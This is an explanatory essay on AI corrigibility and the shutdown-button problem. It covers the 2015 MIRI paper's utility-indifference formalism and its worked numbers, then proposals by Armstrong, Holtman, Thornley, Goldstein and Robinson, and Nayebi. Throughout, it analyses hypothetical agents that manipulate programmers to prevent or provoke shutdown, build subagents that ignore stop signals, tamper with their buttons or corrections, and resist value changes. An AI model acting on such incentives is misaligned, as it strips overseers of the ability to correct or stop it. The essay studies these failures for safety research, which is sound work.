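*Agent Foundations*, a MIRI technical report, set out three challenges in building a machine more intelligent than people. The machine has to pursue its goals reliably, someone has to specify goals worth pursuing, and the machine has to cooperate with its programmers as they improve it, since early mistakes are inevitable. Soares and Fallenstein put corrigibility under the third challenge, in the section "Error-Tolerant Agent Designs".

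The first of the section's three technical problems is corrigibility. The second is utility indifference, which the agenda describes as making an agent switch its preferences on demand without an incentive to cause or prevent the switch. The third is domesticity, or giving an agent a reason to have a low impact on the world. This material was scattered through Bostrom's book, but the agenda groups it together as ways of surviving the programmers' errors.

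Domesticity was on the list, although nobody could define low impact satisfactorily. Soares and Fallenstein asked how to tell an agent not to affect the physical world when its memory is physical. They also asked how to forbid big changes when the agent influences its programmers, who influence everything else in unpredictable ways.

They chose these problems partly because people couldn't safely leave them to machines. An AI with poor vision could still do useful engineering work on computer vision, and most goals would give it a reason to improve its own sight. But if an AI has an incentive to deceive people, they can't safely ask it to design one without that incentive, because they couldn't trust its answer. Good's idea of a docile machine had faced the same difficulty.

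The agenda also frames the problem differently from the paper's list, as a question of what sort of reasoning can reflect the fact that an agent "is incomplete and potentially flawed in dangerous ways". An agent could meet all four requirements on the list because its designers had balanced its incentives carefully, without representing itself as flawed. According to the paper, its authors were not close to formalizing an agent that understood it might be flawed. Both documents say that ordinary uncertainty about values isn't enough. According to the agenda, an agent that learns its values by observation would still resist changes to the framework it learns with, and the paper makes the same point with its example of the agent that drugs people. MIRI therefore worked on the shutdown button for the time being and hoped that what it learned would apply more generally.

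### First responses and later meanings

Soares announced the paper on LessWrong, where much of the discussion was about repairing its formulas. One reader questioned whether the subject was needed, arguing that a self-improving AI would pass through human-level intelligence quickly. Before that it would be too weak to manipulate anyone, and afterwards it would be far too late to fix it. Soares answered that corrigibility concerned the period between when a system begins to model its operators and when nothing they do matters any more. He accepted that this period might be short by default, and said this was why it was important to make it as long as possible. The programmers in Bostrom's account faced the same problem when replacing an AI's temporary goal.

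Another reader thought the idea sounded familiar, and a reply mentioned "adjustable autonomy", an existing field that studies how machines and people should share control, but said that it didn't address resistance arising from the machine's own goals. Somebody else compared corrigibility to a saving throw, a dice roll that gives a character in a role-playing game a last chance to escape harm. One of those working on the problem warned that corrigibility wouldn't save everybody. All the work so far assumed that designers could specify the utility function in detail, that it would stay the same as the system changed, and that it could still refer to an outside object such as a button after the system had completely revised its model of the world. He considered corrigibility a precaution for people already building a Friendly AI, not something they could add to a system built without such care.

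The term soon reached a more conventional part of the field. In *Corrigibility in AI systems*, Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, and Patrick LaVictoire, who had joined MIRI in March 2015, asked for $200,000 over two years to study corrigibility. They took the term from Soares and colleagues but were more hopeful that uncertainty could help. They suggested that an agent trying to maximize a person's utility without knowing what it is might accept shutdown, because the button press is evidence that the agent has made a mistake. They said they would either prove this or show that it was impossible. In 2017, Russell's group at Berkeley partly answered the question with the off-switch game.

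Russell and LaVictoire also raised a difficulty that the four requirements don't cover. A robot that has learned to care about relieving suffering might ignore its operators' latest order and leave for a distant country in the middle of a humanitarian crisis. Its values seem admirable, but it isn't corrigible. They added that a robot must verify that an order comes from its authorized operator and that nobody is forcing the operator to give it. The paper's list refers to "the programmers" throughout and treats their identity as known.

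The word now covers much more than the paper's list. Christiano used it in 2017 in what he called the broadest possible sense, for an AI that helps him find and correct his mistakes, keeps him informed, clarifies his preferences and leaves him in effective control of his resources. Carey and Everitt make obedience central, describing corrigibility as following a human overseer's instructions without inappropriately influencing the overseer. In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Max Harms proposed making corrigibility an AI's only goal, arguing that any other goal gives it a reason to resist. According to the interview's summary, essentially nobody had tested the idea. In its constitution for Claude, a published account of how it wants the models to behave, Anthropic asks Claude not to undermine human oversight but lets it object openly and decline work it considers wrong.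 This requires less than obedience and keeps the paper's distinction between disagreeing with a correction and acting to prevent it.

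## The shutdown problem as the 2015 paper formalized it

In the mathematical part of "Corrigibility", Soares and colleagues simplified the problem to three steps for an agent with a shutdown button. The agent acts, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. It can use its first action to do ordinary work, but also to deceive the programmers, block the button or build other machines. Its second action determines whether it shuts down.

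The programmers start with two utility functions. Uₙ, for normal operation, is their first attempt to say what they want, and they don't fully trust it. Uₛ rewards shutting down. They have to combine the two into a single function, U, that meets five conditions:

1. If somebody presses the button, U gives the agent a reason to shut down.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent a press.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
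4. U gives the agent a reason to build subagents and successors only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent maximizes Uₙ.

Soares and colleagues did not expect anyone to fit such a button to a real machine. They assumed somebody could write Uₛ, though they admitted this was unrealistic. Shutdown is simple for an agent that runs on one computer, which could save its state and cut the power. But if an agent is halfway through constructing a building, halting the heavy machinery at once might endanger people nearby, while taking down the unfinished structure would keep parts of the agent running for hours or days.

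### What should shutting down be worth?

The simplest combination uses Uₙ if the button stays unpressed and Uₛ if somebody presses it. If Uₛ assigns a fixed utility *c* to shutting down and less to anything else, the agent shuts down after a press whatever *c* is, but *c* affects what it does beforehand.

Suppose the agent's default action is worth 10 if the button stays unpressed, and leaves a 50% chance of a press. A manipulative action, such as misleading the programmers, is worth only 9 but lowers the chance of a press to 10%. The expected utilities are

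default: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × *c*) = 5 + 0.5*c*

manipulation: (0.9 × 9) + (0.1 × *c*) = 8.1 + 0.1*c*.

The agent therefore manipulates the programmers whenever *c* is below 7.75. Theorem 1 of the paper generalizes this result to any costly action that makes a press less likely. The agent will take such an action if *c* is low enough.

Theorem 2 covers the opposite case. If the manipulative action instead raises the chance of a press to 90%, it is worth 0.9 + 0.9*c*, and the agent takes it whenever *c* is above 10.25.

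| Value of shutting down, *c* | Default action | Making a press less likely | Making a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.5 | 8.6 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 12 | 11 | 9.3 | 11.7 |

Soares and colleagues thought a high *c* could be very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach the button might deliberately cause harm to get it pressed.

Any *c* between 7.75 and 10.25 avoids both kinds of manipulation in this example, but the range shrinks as the agent loses less utility by manipulating. If the loss is 0.1 instead of 1, *c* has to lie between 9.775 and 10.025. The safest choice is 10, the most the agent can get if the button stays unpressed.

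The programmers would have to know that amount in advance, and it can change while the agent is running. If the agent wins a lottery and its default action is now worth 20, leaving the programmers alone is worth 15, and spending 1 to make a press unlikely is worth (0.9 × 19) + (0.1 × 10) = 18.1. If the default action's value instead falls to 4, leaving them alone is worth 7, and spending 1 to make a press likely is worth 9.3. The value of shutting down therefore has to change with the value of the default action.

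### The correction for indifference

Soares and colleagues achieved this with a variation on Armstrong's utility indifference. U equals Uₙ if the button stays unpressed, and Uₛ + *f*(*a*₁) if somebody presses it, where *a*₁ is the agent's first action and

*f*(*a*₁) = E[Uₙ ; no press, *a*₁] − E[Uₛ ; press, *a*₁].

The first term is the normal utility the agent would expect after that action if it learned that nobody had pressed the button. Adding it compensates the agent for being stopped, so the agent has no reason to prevent a press. The second term is the utility the agent expects under Uₛ after a press. Subtracting it removes the agent's incentive to cause a press.

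In the example, suppose shutting down is worth 3 under Uₛ. After the default action, *f* is 10 − 3 = 7, so the agent gets 3 + 7 = 10 if the button is pressed, the same as if it isn't. After the manipulative action, *f* is 6, and the agent gets 9 in both cases. The agent therefore prefers the default action, however either action changes the chance of a press.

The designers can calculate *f* even though its definition looks circular. *f* depends on what the agent will do after a press, which depends on U, which contains *f*. But by the time the agent takes its last action, *f* is a fixed number, and adding the same number to every option doesn't change which one is best. The designers can therefore work out the last action from Uₛ alone and then use it to find *f*. This also proves Theorem 3, that after observing a press, an agent acts just as if Uₛ were its only goal.

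According to Theorem 4, the agent prefers the first action with the higher expected Uₙ given that nobody presses the button. It won't give up any of this expected utility, however little, to change the chance of a press. Theorem 5 restates this in terms of behaviour. Before the observation, the agent acts exactly like one that pursues Uₙ and believes nobody will press the button. If nobody does, it goes on pursuing Uₙ.

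The agent therefore shuts down when told to and works normally until then. But acting as if nobody will press the button causes two serious failures.

### Subagents that nobody can stop

In the paper's example, an agent writes the software for all the heavy machinery on a construction project. It could make the machinery halt safely after someone presses the shutdown button. Suppose this takes a little extra work and lowers the project's value from 10 to 9.99, and that Uₛ assigns 0 to a safe halt and −1,000,000 to machinery that keeps running.

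| Software | Value without a press | Value by Uₛ after a press | Correction, *f* | Total after a press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the button | 9.99 | 0 | 9.99 | 9.99 |
| Ignores the button | 10 | −1,000,000 | 1,000,010 | 10 |

The agent writes the software that ignores the button. The correction cancels the entire loss because it subtracts whatever the agent expects to get by Uₛ, even if that is a disaster. By Theorem 6, the agent always prefers an action that is better by Uₙ, no matter how small the advantage is or how much worse the action is by Uₛ.

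The crude combination without *f* would have done better here. With a 50% chance of a button press, the agent would value the obedient software at about 5 and the other software at about −500,000. Adding *f* stops the agent from manipulating people, but it also removes the agent's reason to keep its machines stoppable.

Soares and colleagues thought this would be hard to fix, since the refund is central to how indifference works. They saw a conflict between having an agent maximize Uₙ until somebody presses the button and having it spend effort preparing for a press, and they didn't know how much effort would be right. An agent told to stay stoppable above all else might use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down.

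### Did Armstrong's version avoid this failure?

The two papers that Armstrong contributed to the 2015 workshop differ on subagents. In "Corrigibility", he and his co-authors wrote that his version of indifference "averts" the problem with subagents, though it still makes agents act as if they had false beliefs and take bad gambles. In footnote 30 of his paper on motivated value selection, Armstrong conceded that his agent might not be motivated to preserve the machinery that updates its values, or "could create subagents without the value updating component". He suggested in the main text that a small tweak might resolve such issues but didn't describe one.

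Armstrong's formulas support the footnote. When his agent's goal changes from *u* to *v*, the correction adds the *u* it gives up and subtracts the *v* it expects. Suppose the agent can build one of two kinds of machine. The first will switch to the new goal along with the agent, but building it lowers *u* by 0.01. The second will keep pursuing *u* and ruin the agent's prospects as measured by *v*. That ruin lowers *v* and the expected *v* that the correction subtracts by the same amount, so the two cancel. The agent expects 9.99 from building the first kind and 10 from building the second, so it builds the second.

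His method for shutdown has the same weakness. If an agent is indifferent to whether a signal gets through, it plans as if the signal will always fail, so it treats equipping its machines to obey the signal as wasted effort.

The sentence in "Corrigibility" may have had a narrower meaning. The explosives in Armstrong's 2010 proposal destroy the AI without its cooperation, so the AI has no shutdown behaviour to lose by rewriting itself. But the explosives protect people only from the AI's own hardware, and the construction project involves machinery elsewhere. "Corrigibility" cites Armstrong's paper as forthcoming, so it may also refer to a different draft, but the published version does not avoid the subagent failure.

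### Managing the news

The other failure appears when the agent can make a press depend on something it cares about. Suppose it gets 10 by Uₙ if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5.

The agent can instead build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected Uₙ given no press is

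(1 × 10) + (0 × 0) = 10.

The correction makes a press worth the same amount, so the agent values building the arm at 10. The arm ensures that whenever the news is bad, the agent receives what it would have expected if the news had been good, but it has no effect on the coin.

The same reasoning makes very bad gambles attractive. An agent that has a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning 100, and can arrange for the button to be pressed whenever it loses, values the gamble at 100 and would turn down a certain 50 to take it.

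An agent that can't reach its button could commit to doing something destructive after every disappointment, so that its programmers press the button for it. It also has a reason to prevent a press after good news. If an existing arm would press the button when a coin lands heads, the agent will remove the arm. If the programmers tend to press the button after events the agent considers very good, the agent has a reason to change the programmers.

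Armstrong's 2010 method would value the arm at only 5. His agent is indifferent to a random event on the wire between the button and the shutdown mechanism. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, that event decides whether the signal gets through. His correction compares the result when the signal gets through with the result when it doesn't, given the same history, including the toss. Both results are worth 0 because the coin has already landed tails. If the coin lands heads, the agent gets 10 as usual.

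Soares and colleagues used the button press itself as the event. Their correction compares cases where the button is pressed with all the cases where the agent took the same first action and nobody pressed it. The agent can influence which cases those are by building the arm, which moves every bad toss out of the group that determines its compensation. It couldn't do this with Armstrong's event, whose probability is fixed by physics and doesn't depend on the coin.

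The problem's name comes from the philosopher David Lewis's criticism of evidential decision theory, which rates an action by how good the news would be that one had taken it. Lewis thought the theory recommended "an irrational policy of managing the news", since an action can be good news without causing anything good.

### Setting the button by hand

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix this second failure, but left the details for later. Readers worked some of them out online soon after MIRI released the paper.

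One reader proposed compensating the agent according to what it actually observed. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent gets the highest Uₙ it could have achieved after tails, which is 0. Building the arm is then worth 5, the same as watching.

Another reader extended this to subagents by giving shutdown a fixed weight, *p*. Whether or not anyone presses the button, the agent scores its first action as

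(1 − *p*) × (result by Uₙ) + *p* × (result by Uₛ),

where each result assumes the best last action for that function. The agent can't change *p*, so it gains nothing by influencing the press, but it now takes Uₛ into account beforehand. If *p* is 1%, the obedient construction software is worth about 9.89 and the software that ignores the button is worth about −9,990.

A MIRI researcher replied that his group had found something similar and expressed it as a causal intervention. The agent calculates what would happen if somebody set the button to "unpressed", regardless of what would otherwise have caused its state. The agent learns nothing about the coin from this intervention, whereas it would learn that the coin landed heads if it observed that the arm had left the button unpressed.

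The formula he posted doesn't quite remove the problem. It gives an agent whose button has been pressed the average of Uₙ over both results of the toss, which is 5, but it gives an agent whose button stays unpressed the Uₙ of the actual result. With the arm, the agent gets 10 on heads and 5 on tails, so building the arm is worth 7.5, while watching is still worth 5. The agent has to use the intervention in both cases, as in Taylor's later causal indifference, or keep the result of the toss fixed, as the first reader did. The researcher said he wasn't very confident in the formula, because his group had taken a while to notice the problem with the news in their first version.

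Another participant soon found a way to exploit it. Suppose the programmers are certain to press the button, and somebody offers the agent 2 units of Uₙ if the button stays unpressed, in return for 1 unit now. The agent evaluates the offer as if an intervention had set the button to "unpressed", so it expects a net gain of 1 and gives up a unit for a reward it will never receive. The exploit works if the promise depends on the internal record that the intervention overwrites, but not if it depends on what people physically do, which the intervention doesn't change.

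The fixed weight also has to work for decisions with very different stakes. The reader who proposed it imagined an AI that decides to save the world by taking it over and considers the stakes too high to divert any effort to making its army of subagents stoppable. He thought Uₛ would have to penalize large failures much more heavily than small ones.

### Holtman's car factory

In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, Holtman (2019) tested these ideas with a simulated agent that runs a car factory. The agent scores 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric one. After six steps, people press a button because they no longer want petrol cars, and each petrol car then scores −2. The agent usually builds ten cars per step, but it can build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby people to press the button earlier or later. Without a correction, it lobbies them to press it later.

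When Holtman gave the agent the 2015 correction, he found a problem that doesn't appear in the three-step model. His agent predicts the future perfectly, so just before a press it is certain that the press is coming. It then can't calculate what it would expect given no press, because no press has a probability of zero. Holtman had the simulator substitute a zero for the missing value, and the agent went on lobbying. The agent also managed the news when Holtman offered it a gamble. Winning doubled production for one step, while losing produced nothing and triggered an arm that pressed the button. The agent took the gamble at every probability of winning he tried, including 30%.

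Holtman's own correction is

*f* = V(normal goal) − V(shutdown goal),

where V is the future reward that an agent with that goal would expect, starting from the moment just after the press. By then the agent has already won or lost its gamble, so an unlucky agent is compensated only for what an unlucky agent could still have achieved. With this correction, the simulated agent stops lobbying and won't take the gamble if its chance of winning is below 50%.

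But the agent still plans as if nobody will ever press the button. One step before someone presses it, the agent interrupts production to build an improved petrol line that it never uses. It also won't give up even one car to protect the equipment it will need to make electric cars. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any situation in which an agent with the shutdown goal could not achieve a minimum score, and made maintaining such equipment a sixth condition.

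The penalty helps with some subagents. If the agent can build a second petrol line and choose whether the subagent running it obeys or ignores stop signals, it now chooses one that obeys. It doesn't have the same reason to choose an obedient subagent if the second line makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown goal is measured in finished cars. Holtman suggested several remedies, such as making stoppable components cheaper to buy. But for his proof, he assumed that an advanced agent would keep control of its subagents anyway, since it might later want them to do something else.

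Holtman presents his agent as satisfying all five conditions, but it therefore meets the one on subagents partly by assumption. The assumption is plausible but may not be enough. An agent that can stop the engine line still needs a reason to do so after the button is pressed, and a shutdown goal that doesn't cover engines doesn't give it one.

His proofs also exclude what he calls hostile universes. In one, a weasel chews through the agent's wiring and nothing can stop it. In another, a cat offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction, and the agent refuses four cars but accepts six. Designers also have to make sure that the agent loses something by disabling the button, because an agent that is indifferent to whether the button is pressed will disable it for a 1% rise in production.

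An online critic doubted that anyone could reliably identify the event "people are pressing the button" in a general AI's picture of the world and distinguish it from a rock falling on the button. Holtman answered that his agent stops in either case, and that he preferred an occasional accidental stop to relying on the agent to tell the difference. He claimed only to reduce the risk. In the 2020 version of his paper, he mentions later work in which he found an agent that meets all six conditions but is still less corrigible than people would want. Meeting the formal conditions is therefore not enough to make an agent corrigible in the ordinary sense.

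### Changing the terms of the problem

Soares and colleagues wondered whether a solution might require giving up utility maximization. Thornley gave it up by proposing agents that have no preference between courses of events of different lengths. His statement of the shutdown problem also omits the separate condition on subagents in the 2015 list.

Thornley's theorem about ordinary agents depends on six assumptions. Thorstad objects mainly to the assumption that an agent doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows. A machine that cares what people want would see a difference between obeying a request to shut down and evading it. It would also learn from the request that carrying on might be disastrous. Thorstad compares such a machine to his dog, which would like to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. The objection limits how many agents the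 theorem covers, but it doesn't help programmers when they have failed to make the machine care about what they want, which is when they most need the button.

Thorstad also describes how Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents following Thornley's approach. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. Training rewarded them for collecting as many coins as possible in whatever time they had, and for choosing short and long runs equally often. The agents learned to do both almost perfectly.

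Thorstad thinks such agents sacrifice too much for safety. In one grid, a run lasts two steps unless the agent presses the button, which adds three more. An ordinary agent presses it and collects both coins. An agent trained to be neutral presses it only about half the time, and would do the same if the longer run offered a thousand coins. That is a real loss when nobody minds if the agent carries on. But an agent that always takes the longer run when that earns more coins has the incentive that Cullen and colleagues were trying to remove.

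*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines Thornley's approach with the idea behind the off-switch game. It treats shutdown as a special case of a game in which a machine assists a person. When the person wants a shutdown, the machine must always have a better option than blocking it.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Pamela Robinson dropped a different condition. In "Shutdown-Seeking AI", they proposed building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down. Designers would get useful work from such an AI by making shutdown the reward for completing a task. The AI would have no reason to fight for its survival. If it became dangerously capable, it would probably use its new abilities to shut itself down, which would warn its makers.

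This proposal deliberately allows the danger described in Theorem 2. An AI that values shutdown above everything else has a reason to frighten people into pressing the button. Goldstein and Robinson argued that designers could overcome this problem. Their proposal assumes that the AI has no easy shortcut to shutdown, since otherwise it would do no work, and that the shortest route doesn't involve harming people. How the designers define the goal also matters, because an AI that wants to stay off permanently might first try to make sure nobody can restart it.

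### Nayebi's ranked goals

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2026), Nayebi claimed "the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game". His agent adds together five separate scores with very unequal weights. From most to least weight, the scores reward deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little irreversible effect and doing the task.

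The weights have to be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for disobedience. Suppose the task is worth between −10 and 10 and has a weight of 1. Weights of 73 for deference, 50 for access to the switch, 42 for truth and 41 for low impact can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that waits for approval instead of acting at once gains 2 × 73 = 146 on deference. It can lose at most 84 + 41 + 20 = 145 on truth, impact and the task combined, so it waits.

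Nayebi proved that such an agent always waits for approval when it can, whatever it believes about the task, because the weight on deference exceeds anything it could gain by acting at once. The robot in the original off-switch game waits only if it is uncertain enough and trusts the person's judgment. Both need a person there to review the action, so Wiener's objection about speed applies to them. The agent in the 2015 model instead works by itself until somebody presses a button.

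The design also resembles the penalties that Soares and colleagues rejected, because the task still gives the agent a reason to mislead people and the other scores outweigh that reason. Nayebi counts a message as truthful if it follows from the facts and the agent's observations, so a demonstration that is accurate in every detail but misleading overall passes. He relies on the low-impact score to block misleading statements that lead to irreversible results, so the guarantee depends on how well that score measures impact.

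He meets the condition on subagents by definition. In his model, an agent creates another agent through a special action, and his main theorem assumes that this action copies all five scores into the new agent. This is a reasonable instruction to engineers, but it doesn't settle whether an agent free to write any software, as in the construction project, would choose to make that software stoppable.

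Nayebi's theorem for several rounds also applies to fewer agents than his claim suggests. Let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next round relative to the present one, and let *M* be the largest total score possible in a round. The theorem requires the low-impact score to outweigh the task by more than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ). That margin can't be larger than the weight on low impact, which is the smallest of the four safety weights and therefore less than a quarter of *M*. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9. The theorem therefore covers only agents that value each round less than a ninth as much as the one before, and such agents have little reason to undertake long projects.

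The theorem allows for errors in learning the scores and in planning, but its bound on the chance of failure grows very quickly with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, the bound contains a factor that exceeds a billion after ten rounds, so the theorem guarantees little unless the errors are almost zero.

Nayebi acknowledges that his framework isn't ready for current language models, and that researchers still need ways to learn the five scores. He also proved that if an attacker can rewrite an agent, no general procedure can determine whether the result will ever violate corrigibility, though one can check a limited number of steps. He showed that corrigibility and benefit are independent, since an agent can obey every shutdown command and still do more harm than good. To guarantee a benefit on average, he had to assume that the overseer always stops the agent when its action is expected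 to be worse than shutting down.
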